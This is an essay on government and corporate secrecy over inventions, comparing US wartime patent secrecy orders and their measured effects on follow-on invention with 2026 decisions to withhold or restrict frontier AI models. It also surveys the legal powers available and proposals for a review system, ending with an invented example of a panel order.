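The effects lasted about 15 years after the office lifted nearly all the orders. A firm that has hired people and bought equipment for a new line of research would have to pay again to return to the old one. The 1951 law allowing secrecy orders in peacetime also meant that firms still faced the risk that had driven some of them away from their old research.

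### Chemicals missing from a catalogue

An order could also keep a product off the market. Gross looked for evidence of this in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the one with the most secrecy orders. He searched for 572 word stems for chemicals and processes that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, including 45 that had first appeared in secret patents.

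None of these 45 stems appeared in the 1944 catalogue, and only one appeared in 1946. If they had appeared at the same rate as the other 527, the 1944 catalogue would have listed about four and the 1946 catalogue about five. By the 1955 edition the difference had almost disappeared, with 13% of the secret stems listed and 15% of the others.

This is suggestive evidence from a single company. Only 13 of the secret stems came from Du Pont's own patents, and the result depends mainly on words from other firms' patents. Du Pont may have held back its own products, or it may have been unable to license or buy products from others. The result for word stems also weakened when Gross allowed for one-letter errors in the scanned text. Customers may have bought a substitute that did the same job, in which case the inventor lost sales but the public lost much less.

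### Five years of secrecy or five months

Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross therefore used the fact that most secrecy orders were lifted on the same day in November 1945. An application from the autumn of 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from June 1945 for five months at most. If secrecy discourages follow-on inventions, the early applications should have led to fewer of them than the late ones, relative to other patents of the same class and year.

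Among owners without government research contracts, patents kept secret longer were less likely to be cited later, relative to comparable patents. Secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents to receive any citation by 1979. Those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, presumably because officials had chosen important inventions and secrecy was too brief to hide them. The difference between the two years is 12.9 points, or nearly 15% of the 86% citation rate among all patents. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 22 points.

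Gross found no such pattern among government contractors. Contractors could ask for permission to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers, so the information may still have reached many of the people best placed to use it.

Two other checks support the idea that secrecy caused the difference. Owners cited their own secret patents about as often however long the secrecy lasted, as expected, since they already knew the invention. Patents that officials evaluated but did not make secret showed no trend over the war years.

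The citations are an imperfect measure. The patent office began printing them only in February 1947, so the data miss any earlier follow-on invention. Patent examiners, rather than inventors, supplied most of them, so a citation in this period shows that two inventions were closely related but doesn't prove that one inventor had learned from the other.

### One step back in the chain

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied what happens while an order is still in force. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they counted citations to the earlier patents that the secret inventions built on.

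Suppose a secret radar antenna improves on one patented in 1980. If the new antenna were public, other engineers could improve it further, and some of their patents would also cite the 1980 patent. If secrecy prevents those improvements, the 1980 patent should receive fewer citations. Examiners recorded which earlier patents each secret application built on, so the economists could identify those earlier patents after the secrecy order ended.

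They then needed to know how many citations those earlier patents would have received without the secrecy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues answered this by matching patents at two levels:

1. They paired each secret patent with published patents of the same class and filing year. All of these came from examiners who had handled at least one secret application, which made the subjects more alike.
2. They matched the earlier patents behind the secret inventions with earlier patents behind the published ones. The members of each match shared a class, a filing year and an owner's location, American or foreign. They had also received exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so until then they had looked equally promising.

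The main analysis covers orders that lasted at least three years, because shorter ones hardly delayed publication. At the time, the patent office published patents only when it granted them, typically after about 23 months. Few patents passed every filter, so the result is based on 505 earlier patents connected with 297 secret ones, and on 1,244 matched patents.

During the secrecy period, the earlier patents behind secret inventions averaged 2.33 citations, compared with 3.72 for their matches. After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that secrecy reduced citations by 41%. The estimate is 29% with a statistical model better suited to small counts. For orders of six years or more, it is 43% with the main method.

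The economists also counted later patents with text similar to the earlier patents, a measure that doesn't depend on citations. Secrecy reduced the number of similar patents by about a quarter, or by about half when only very close matches were counted. Orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect, which is what one would expect if delayed publication caused the reduction.

The estimates suggest that the fall in citations was not just a result of inventors continuing to invent in sensitive fields but no longer applying for patents. If it were, citations should have fallen most among defence contractors, who knew most about secrecy orders. But citations from the Defense Department's research contractors fell by about 27%, compared with about 72% for everyone else. Citations also fell by about 38% in patent classes where none of the secret inventions belonged.

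The effect on citations from owners within 500 kilometres was too small to distinguish from zero, but the effect on citations from owners further away was clear. De Rassenfosse and colleagues infer that people who work near each other learn about new technology in many ways, while those further away depend more on published documents.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups, because the agencies may have chosen inventions for reasons that don't appear in patent data. The sample also omits inventions that are still secret. These may have the most military value, and the effect of keeping them secret could be larger or smaller than in the sample.

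### The "lost generation"

Both studies describe a lost or missing generation of inventions, but the phrase refers to something different in each. In Gross's study, it refers to the inventions that would have followed the original before it became public. Gross traced the difference between long and short secrecy to patents filed three or four years after the original, which for a 1940 application means 1943 and 1944, when the original was still secret. The difference fades among later patents, so engineers seem to have returned to the ideas once they were public.

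In the later period, the loss continued after the orders had ended. The earlier patents that secret inventions built on were about 1.4 citations behind by the end of the secrecy period and about 2.5 behind five years later, even though anyone could by then read the secret patents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that the lost inventions were not simply delayed.

The two studies differ on what happens when secrecy ends. In the wartime data, the gap is no longer detectable among patents filed five years after the original. For an application from 1940, that is around the time the secrecy orders were lifted en masse. In the later data, the gap was still growing five years after publication. The economists stopped counting at that point, so they could have missed a later recovery.

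Even if secrecy has a large effect on individual inventions, it may slow the whole field less, because engineers can pursue other ideas. The patent classes with the most wartime secrecy orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948. Gross cautions that the end of the government's war research could also explain the dip, and that there is no good comparison group for measuring the total effect of secrecy.

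Neither study measures the harm that secrecy prevented. If an order kept a foreign army from copying a radar set, that would not appear in patent or citation data. De Rassenfosse and colleagues treat the 41% fall in follow-on invention as evidence that the law works, because it shows that the secret inventions had become much less visible. The same fall was a loss to American engineers. Whether that loss was justified depends on the invention. Losing two-fifths of the improvements might be acceptable for a nuclear weapon design, but hardly for a ship paint that the Navy later advertises for licensing.

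### Claims for compensation

Only the owner of the secret application can claim compensation under the law, not the competitors and later inventors whose losses appear in the two studies.

The U.S. Code's *Right to compensation* allows the owner of an invention under a secrecy order to seek compensation from the agency that requested the order, once the patent office has confirmed that only the order is preventing a patent. The owner can apply until six years after the patent is issued. Compensation can cover the damage caused by secrecy, the government's use of the invention, or both.

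The compensation procedure in the U.S. Code's *Title 35* favours the agency. The agency can agree a full settlement with the owner. If they disagree, it can pay at most 75% of the sum it considers fair, and the owner must sue for the rest. For example, if the agency values the damage at $1 million and the owner values it at $3 million, the agency can pay at most $750,000, and the owner must sue even for the other $250,000 that the agency thinks is due. An owner can also skip this step, wait for the patent and sue in the Court of Federal Claims. People who made the invention while working full-time for the government cannot claim.

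Nestor quotes the House committee's verdict of 1980 that the right to compensation appears "more illusory than real". The court cases show several reasons.

A trial over compensation could reveal the secret. Otto Halpern, who in 1945 could not tell officials exactly what the commercial rights to a radar-absorbing coating were worth, later sued for compensation. In 1958 an appeals court allowed a closed trial if it could be held without serious risk to military secrets. An active secrecy order therefore does not rule out a lawsuit, but Nestor expects the government to succeed in blocking a claim that would require disclosing new classified information to the parties.

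Inventors seeking compensation must also prove that the secrecy order harmed them. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2012) summarises the earlier decisions. In *Constant* (1980), a court let an inventor sue even though the order had not delayed the patent, but required damages that were more than "purely speculative". In *Weiss* (2002), an appeals court upheld the rejection of a claim because no evidence showed that anyone had wanted to license the invention. A strict secrecy order bars the owner from describing the invention to potential customers, and so prevents the owner from collecting the evidence courts require.

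The Honeywell case concerned night-vision goggles, which amplify faint light, especially red and infrared. A full-colour cockpit display can overwhelm them. In October 1985 Allied, which later became part of Honeywell, applied for a patent on a way to use the two together. The Navy obtained a secrecy order in April 1986. An examiner found the application acceptable in November 1987, but the order stayed in force until September 2000, and the patent followed in 2002.

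David McLure, the Navy engineer who reviewed the application for secrecy, also belonged to a panel that was rewriting the military standard for cockpit lighting. Honeywell argued that the government had used what it learned from the application. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled that the secrecy law requires compensation for government use only if the use results from disclosure of the application. It found that Honeywell had not shown this. Other Navy engineers had made the technical decisions, and they had been experimenting with coloured filters before the application arrived.

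Honeywell received nothing under the secrecy law for a secrecy order that lasted more than 14 years. The court awarded it $1,892,551, plus compensation for delay, because the government had infringed the patent. The award was based on a 4.2% royalty on display equipment in three types of aircraft. Courthouse News reports that the government later paid $75 million to settle the dispute over its use of the technology after the patent was issued, and received a permanent licence. The $75 million therefore came from ordinary patent rights, which Honeywell could enforce only once the secrecy had ended.

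In 2010 an appeals court rejected a claim by the inventor Alton Hornback, holding that the secrecy law gives no right to compensation for government use after the patent has been issued, according to the law firm Finnegan's *Invention Secrecy Act Provides No Relief to Patent Owners for Government Use* (2010).

### Who loses when a company withholds a model

An AI developer that withholds a model loses sales but can keep using the model in its own research. Gross suggests that established firms can benefit from secrecy because their rivals lose information and are less able to compete. In AI this advantage could be large. Anthropic's policy considers the possibility that a model could double the pace of a company's research. If a withheld model did this, six months of exclusive use would produce a year's progress at the previous pace.

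Leading competitors may lose little when a developer withholds a model, since OpenAI had one about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. Universities, independent researchers and small companies cannot train such a model themselves, so they must wait until someone offers them one.

Like the wartime contractors, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had permission to work with something that others could not see. They found thousands of flaws that they considered serious. Software companies outside the programme had only weaker tools, at least until GPT-5.5 went on sale. But the partners' results do not measure what the outsiders lost. Measuring that loss would require knowing how many of the flaws the partners would have found without the model, and how many attacks the outsiders avoided because criminals could not use it either.

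The restrictions on Fable 5, the public version, give a rough idea of the research at stake. In August Anthropic removed most of the blocks that had sent biology and chemistry questions to an older model, so by its own later judgement those blocks had been unnecessary. For several weeks, then, biologists with harmless questions still got answers, but worse ones than Fable 5 could have given. Researchers in virology and toxicology continued to get worse answers after August.

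Government restrictions spread the burden differently. The June 2026 export directive cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, including customers whose work had nothing to do with security. When the NSA asked for a pause in AI research on cryptography, the developers themselves lost months of work. Anthropic could not use its own model for that research, which makes the pause more like a strict secrecy order than a company's decision to withhold a product.

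The 41% estimate should not be applied to AI models. De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied forced secrecy for a select set of technologies, and they warn that voluntary decisions about secrecy may have different effects. They also measured the effect of secrecy on inventions whose methods would otherwise have been published. AI companies usually keep their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders would learn little about the method even if a company released the model.

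Short secrecy orders were harmless for a reason that also doesn't apply to AI models. An order of less than a year didn't harm later inventors because the patent office would have taken that long anyway, whereas a company can sell a finished model at once. Models also become outdated quickly. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. If a model stays among the best for six months, nine weeks is about a third of its most useful life.

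The loss from withholding a model is harder to study than the loss from patent secrecy because researchers who lack access to a model leave no gap in citations to measure. Economists could use the change in August to compare fields of biology that regained access with virology and toxicology, which did not, and see whether the number of new papers or software tools diverged. The comparison would be imperfect because the blocked fields are unusual in other ways.

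Anthropic has better information than any outsider because it knows which requests its safeguards diverted. A breakdown of those requests by field, with an estimate of how many were harmless, would show much more clearly whom the restrictions were burdening.

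## Legal powers and proposals for a review system

In 2026, Anthropic chose to withhold an AI model, the Commerce Department stopped two others with an export directive, and the NSA obtained a research pause by asking for one. Congress has passed no law for such decisions, so an official who wants to keep a model or a finding from the public has to use a law written for something else or rely on the company's consent.

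### Why the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover models

Every step of the Invention Secrecy Act depends on a patent application. Under the U.S. Code, even the harm that justifies a secrecy order must come from publishing an application or granting a patent. If a company trains a model or discovers a weakness but never applies for a patent, the commissioner cannot issue a secrecy order.

If an AI company applied to patent a training method, an agency could request a secrecy order on it. The company could probably still sell access to a model trained that way, because customers never see the method. A mathematical weakness in an encryption scheme is even further outside the Act's scope, since US patents do not cover abstract ideas.

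Even inventors who want a patent can publish first, and a secrecy order would achieve little once an invention is public. Nestor notes that the America Invents Act, in force since 2013, widened the exceptions that let an inventor disclose an invention, including abroad, up to a year before applying. Publishing early can also help the inventor, because a later disclosure by someone else then does not count against the application.

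Congress could extend the Act to models and findings, but the courts have hardly tested whether the existing Act is constitutional. Nestor found only two relevant cases with a free-speech argument. In one, from 2015, the inventors of a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force, but the court would not hear their free-speech claim because their secrecy order had ended before they sued. A suit brought while the order is in force faces the same state-secrets problem as a claim for compensation.

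### Export controls

Export law is the only power the government is known to have used to shut down a frontier model. A June 2026 directive required a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive treated use of a model on Anthropic's computers as an export, even though no weights left the company.

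The government has no general export rule for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced four months later that it would drop the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November and noted that the department had never enforced it. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also lists changes that concern chips and computing. These controls can slow a foreign competitor's training, but they don't govern whether an American company may release a model.

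The department could still write to a single company, as it did in June. Such a letter works quickly but need not have an end date. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Export controls are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because the regulations generally exclude published software.

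### Defence production and atomic energy

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and require companies to supply information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Nobody had challenged that executive order in court when President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

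Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the Defense Production Act is a poor basis for stopping a release. Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. The government might use it to make cloud companies serve approved customers first, and it could call advanced chips a scarce material, but model weights are hardly scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

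Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to rely on a creative reading of an old law. In 2022 the court struck down a climate rule because Congress had not clearly authorised a decision of such economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has the authority to approve model releases or classify AI research, and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly.

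The Atomic Energy Act is broader within its own subject. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of nuclear material, unless the government has declassified the data. People call such information "born secret" because nobody has to decide to classify it. This applies even to information from a university or a private company, so a workable bomb design would presumably be secret as soon as an AI model produced it. The Act does not cover hacking, biology or the training of AI.

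Ordinary classification is narrower in another way, because the president's rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials could classify an encryption weakness that a company found under a government contract, but they have no clear power to classify one that it found with its own money.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A new law banning publication would have to survive the rule against prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers have used those words as a test ever since.

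Eight years later a federal judge found that an article planned by *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, met that standard. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews, visits to weapons plants and public sources. The Department of Energy argued that this made no difference because the information was "born secret".

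Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March 1979. The government had argued only that the article would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting the bomb, or getting it sooner. Warren found this sufficient, even though the harm was uncertain, because a mistake could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The procedure was awkward for the defence. Warren relied on written statements, without cross-examination, and turned down a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists for a panel of experts. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign secrecy agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and saw the secret evidence, but could not discuss it with their clients.

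The design did not stay secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Government scientists complained that officials' statements in court had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described another design in a letter that a Madison newspaper printed in September. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court had ruled, so Warren's decision does not bind other judges.

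A government that wanted to suppress an AI finding would have some better evidence now than in 2025, when Mark and Scher observed that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. British officials have since confirmed the encryption weaknesses found with AI. But they saw no immediate threat, which would make it harder to convince a judge that publication would do immediate damage.

### Publishing a finding and selling a service

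A ban on publishing a finding and a ban on selling access to a model raise different legal questions. A paper about a weakness in encryption is speech, and a law that classified such papers would be what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. The government would have to meet something like the Pentagon Papers test for each paper it wanted to stop.

A company that answers customers' requests on its own computers is supplying a service. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing system for model releases as an administrative prior restraint if they decide that free-speech law applies at all. Courts can accept such a system if it has four safeguards:

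- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last safeguard creates a difficulty for Mark and Scher's proposal, which would have AI developers show that their models are safe, as drug companies must do before they can sell a medicine. If courts treat the release of a model as speech, the regulator would have to prove that the model is dangerous.

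Publishing a model's weights falls between these cases. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which programmers read, as speech, but did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. The government changed its rules, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher think training algorithms resemble source code and weights resemble object code, since nobody discusses a model's individual numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

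Courts most closely examine laws that single out a subject, and a rule against AI answers about biological weapons would probably count as one. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive a court challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. By that reasoning, a narrow limit on a dangerous service would need less proof of immediate harm than a ban on a scientific paper.

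If a single order covered both a model and all findings from it, a court that found the ban on publishing those findings too broad might also strike down the limits on access to the model. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a separate decision, with a stricter test, for each finding.

### When any one developer can release

When several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, each estimates whether a release would do more good than harm. If one of them is wrongly optimistic and releases its model, the caution of the others achieves little. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every developer is well-meaning and careful, and the risk grows with the number of developers.

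The table is based on five hypothetical developers, each of whom misjudges a release 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can release a capability alone, the chance that a harmful one gets out is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

| Who decides | Harmful capability released | Beneficial capability blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One gatekeeper | 10% | 10% |
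| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A single gatekeeper is much better at stopping harmful releases, but it blocks one beneficial capability in ten, and developers have no other reviewer to turn to. A gatekeeper that expects blame only for harmful releases might block far more than that. The wartime rule that let any one of four agencies have an invention made secret produced errors of this kind.

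In this example, a majority vote makes the fewest mistakes overall, but five reviewers who all rely on the same flawed test would do no better than one, so they need different evidence or expertise. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in this position share their information before acting, and that anyone who disagrees with the rest treat this as a reason to doubt their own judgment.

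The unilateralist's curse is weaker for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it after a mistake. It applies fully to published weights and findings. An American gatekeeper can't stop a foreign developer's release, so the curse would persist among countries even if every American company obeyed it.

### Five proposals compared

Each proposal in the table gives the decision to a different body or changes what that body can do. The entry for a security agency assumes an order modeled on the 1951 Act.

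| | Company decides and reports | Security agency orders | Civilian regulator approves | Government classifies research | Independent panel and court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its own model best | Strong in codes and hacking | Would have to recruit | Depends on the agency | Broad, but from a small pool |
| Conflict of interest | Sales and competition | May want to use the capability | Industry and political pressure | Secrecy can hide mistakes | Members' ties to companies or agencies |
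| Speed | Days | Days or weeks | Slow rules, faster cases | Immediate if born secret | Weeks, after a temporary hold |
| Reasons given | Some, in public reports | Few | Yes | Few | Yes, partly in secret |
| Expiry | None | One year, renewable | Licence can expire | None if born secret | Fixed term |
| Appeal | None for outsiders | To a cabinet secretary | To a court | Difficult | To a court |
| Reach abroad | All the company's customers | Allies with an agreement | US market | Allies with an agreement | Allies with an agreement |

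Legislators in California and New York let companies decide what to release but require them to report. This is the easiest proposal to adopt, and a company that spots a danger can act at once. But reporting gives no one the power to stop a release, so a capability still comes out if the most optimistic developer chooses to release it. Supporters can answer that publicity makes companies more careful, and that any stronger system would need the same information, so reporting is useful whichever body decides.

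The NSA's 2026 proposals come closest to an order from a security agency, though they include no known time limit or appeal. The idea of extending the 1951 system to a new field dates back to at least 2001, when an article by James Parrett, cited by Nestor, recommended using secrecy orders against dangerous biotechnology patents. Critics of a role for the NSA point to its interest in exploiting weaknesses, and VandeHei responds by citing the agency's expertise. Unlike a private request, a formal order would at least give the company an end date and a document to challenge.

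Mark and Scher devote much of their analysis to approval by a civilian regulator, which they compare with the certification of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They would apply it to training, the release of weights and the sale of access. The main problem is delay. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. Getting permission to collect standard information from companies can add over 200 days. By comparison, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 only nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview.

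Mark and Scher answer that Congress can exempt the regulator from these steps, and that agencies already issue about a third of their rules without advance notice. The delays also apply mainly to writing rules. A regulator with a general standard in place could judge a particular model much faster, as long as it could update its tests without repeating the rulemaking process.

Expiry is a useful feature of licences because the developer must then ask for another, whereas the owner of an invention is free to disclose it once a secrecy order ends. Mark and Scher favour licences that expire, because an indefinite one would give the company a lasting legal claim. The drawback for the public is that inaction by the regulator can take a useful model off the market. Congress would have to decide whether permission or restriction should be the default.

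Classifying AI research would aim to keep the methods for building dangerous models secret before anyone uses them. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy in principle and cite the Atomic Energy Act as precedent. They also cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear results starting in 1940. One withheld measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made an error when they measured graphite themselves, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Keeping this result secret may therefore have slowed the German programme, though the physicists withheld it voluntarily.

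Both the free-speech problem and the practical problem are greatest here. AI research spreads by computer, and a person with suitable hardware can start using it immediately, without uranium or a factory. Mark and Scher recommend against blanket bans and would limit classification to direct and immediate threats. This limit makes the proposal more defensible, but it leaves unclassified most of the general methods that would help a competitor build a dangerous model.

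An independent panel with court review would combine earlier proposals. Inman wanted a court to approve restrictions on cryptography, and the study group of the early 1980s designed a review committee with a majority from outside the NSA. Nestor proposes better ways for judges to examine secrecy orders still in force and wants inventors to keep the right to a constitutional ruling after an order ends.

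The panel would need members who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers or recently did. Judges may also defer, as Warren did, to officials who warn of disaster. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, heard mostly from the government in its first decades and granted nearly every request. In 2015 Congress let it appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. The patent system has no such advocate, but the panel could have one from the start. The caseload would be small, since only a few companies train frontier models.

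### What recognition abroad requires

An American order would not bind developers in other countries, but allies could agree to respect it. They have done so for patent secrecy orders since 1961, under NATO's *Agreement for the Mutual Safeguarding of Secrecy of Inventions relating to Defence* (1962), which 14 governments signed in 1960. Before then, an inventor under a secrecy order generally couldn't apply for a patent in an allied country, and so lost protection there.

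Under the agreement, the government that first received the application orders the invention secret and may let the inventor apply in an allied country. The ally must then keep the application secret too and, according to the preamble, "should not be free to refuse". The ally can make the inventor give up any claim against it for losses caused by the secrecy. Only the first government can have the secrecy lifted, after giving the others six weeks' notice and considering their objections as far as possible.

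The allies thus accept each other's decisions without reviewing the reasons, because they already had arrangements for protecting classified information and because the order concerns a specific document that arrives through an agreed channel. National secrecy rules still vary so much that Pieters, in a patent firm's article titled *Patent secrecy laws and defence inventions across NATO member states*, calls the framework outdated and fragmented.

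Recognising an AI order would require more of an ally. European companies might lose access to a model because of an American decision that their governments had no power to review. The ally would also need a law allowing it to stop data centres on its territory from running the model. Governments would probably want to see the test results before recognising an order, so they would need common tests and a secure way to exchange the results. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have taken a first step by publishing a joint assessment of one model.

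Even full recognition would leave a large gap. The NATO procedure covers one inventor's application as it is filed from country to country, but gives no control over a rival outside the alliance. A similar agreement on AI would not bind China, whose developers publish the leading open-weight models, unless it chose to join.

### An illustrative order

The model, the panel and all the numbers in the following illustration are invented. Congress would have to pass a law before anyone could issue such an order.

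On 1 March a developer reports that its new model can break into the control systems of a simulated water plant in four of ten attempts. Of 1,000 disguised requests for help with such attacks, 60 get past the model's safeguards. The chair of a five-member panel imposes a 14-day hold. Mark and Scher note that courts have let officials act before a hearing when the public was in danger, for example by seizing diseased food.

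Government lawyers then argue for an order, and an advocate with a security clearance argues for release. On 12 March the panel votes four to one for a first term of 90 days. The order states the grounds: what the model can do, how often the safeguards failed, and what the public will lose while the order is in force. The dissenting member's reasons go into the same record.

The order stops the developer from offering the model to the general public. Forty water companies and equipment makers may use it to look for flaws in their own systems. The developer's staff may use it if they log and monitor their work. The order does not restrict scientific papers; restricting them would need a separate court decision.

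It also allows release only if the safeguards let through no more than four of 1,000 new attack requests. With that result, the panel could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%, provided the test requests resembled those of real attackers.

The order will end on 10 June unless four members vote to renew it, and a second renewal would need all five. By June the safeguards let through 15 requests in 1,000, and the water companies have repaired most of the flaws they found. Four members vote to renew the order for another 60 days. The fifth argues that a foreign open-weight model will soon have the same ability.

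The developer appeals on 20 June. A judge with access to the secret evidence requires the government to justify the order, and rules within 30 days. The judge upholds the ban on general release but finds it too broad in one respect, because a version that cannot write or run code would pose little danger. The developer puts that version on sale in July.

In early August the safeguards let through three requests in 1,000. The order ends on 9 August, and the developer releases the full model with those safeguards. If someone finds a reliable way around them, the panel can issue a new order, but it must state new grounds. The developer can still claim compensation for the months of lost sales and seek a ruling on whether the order was constitutional.

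The restrictions in this example last just over five months, more than twice as long as Anthropic took to release Fable 5. If open-weight models lagged here by as much as AISI measured in July, attackers could get a similar model without safeguards at about the time the order ended, so renewing it again would do little to protect the water plants.
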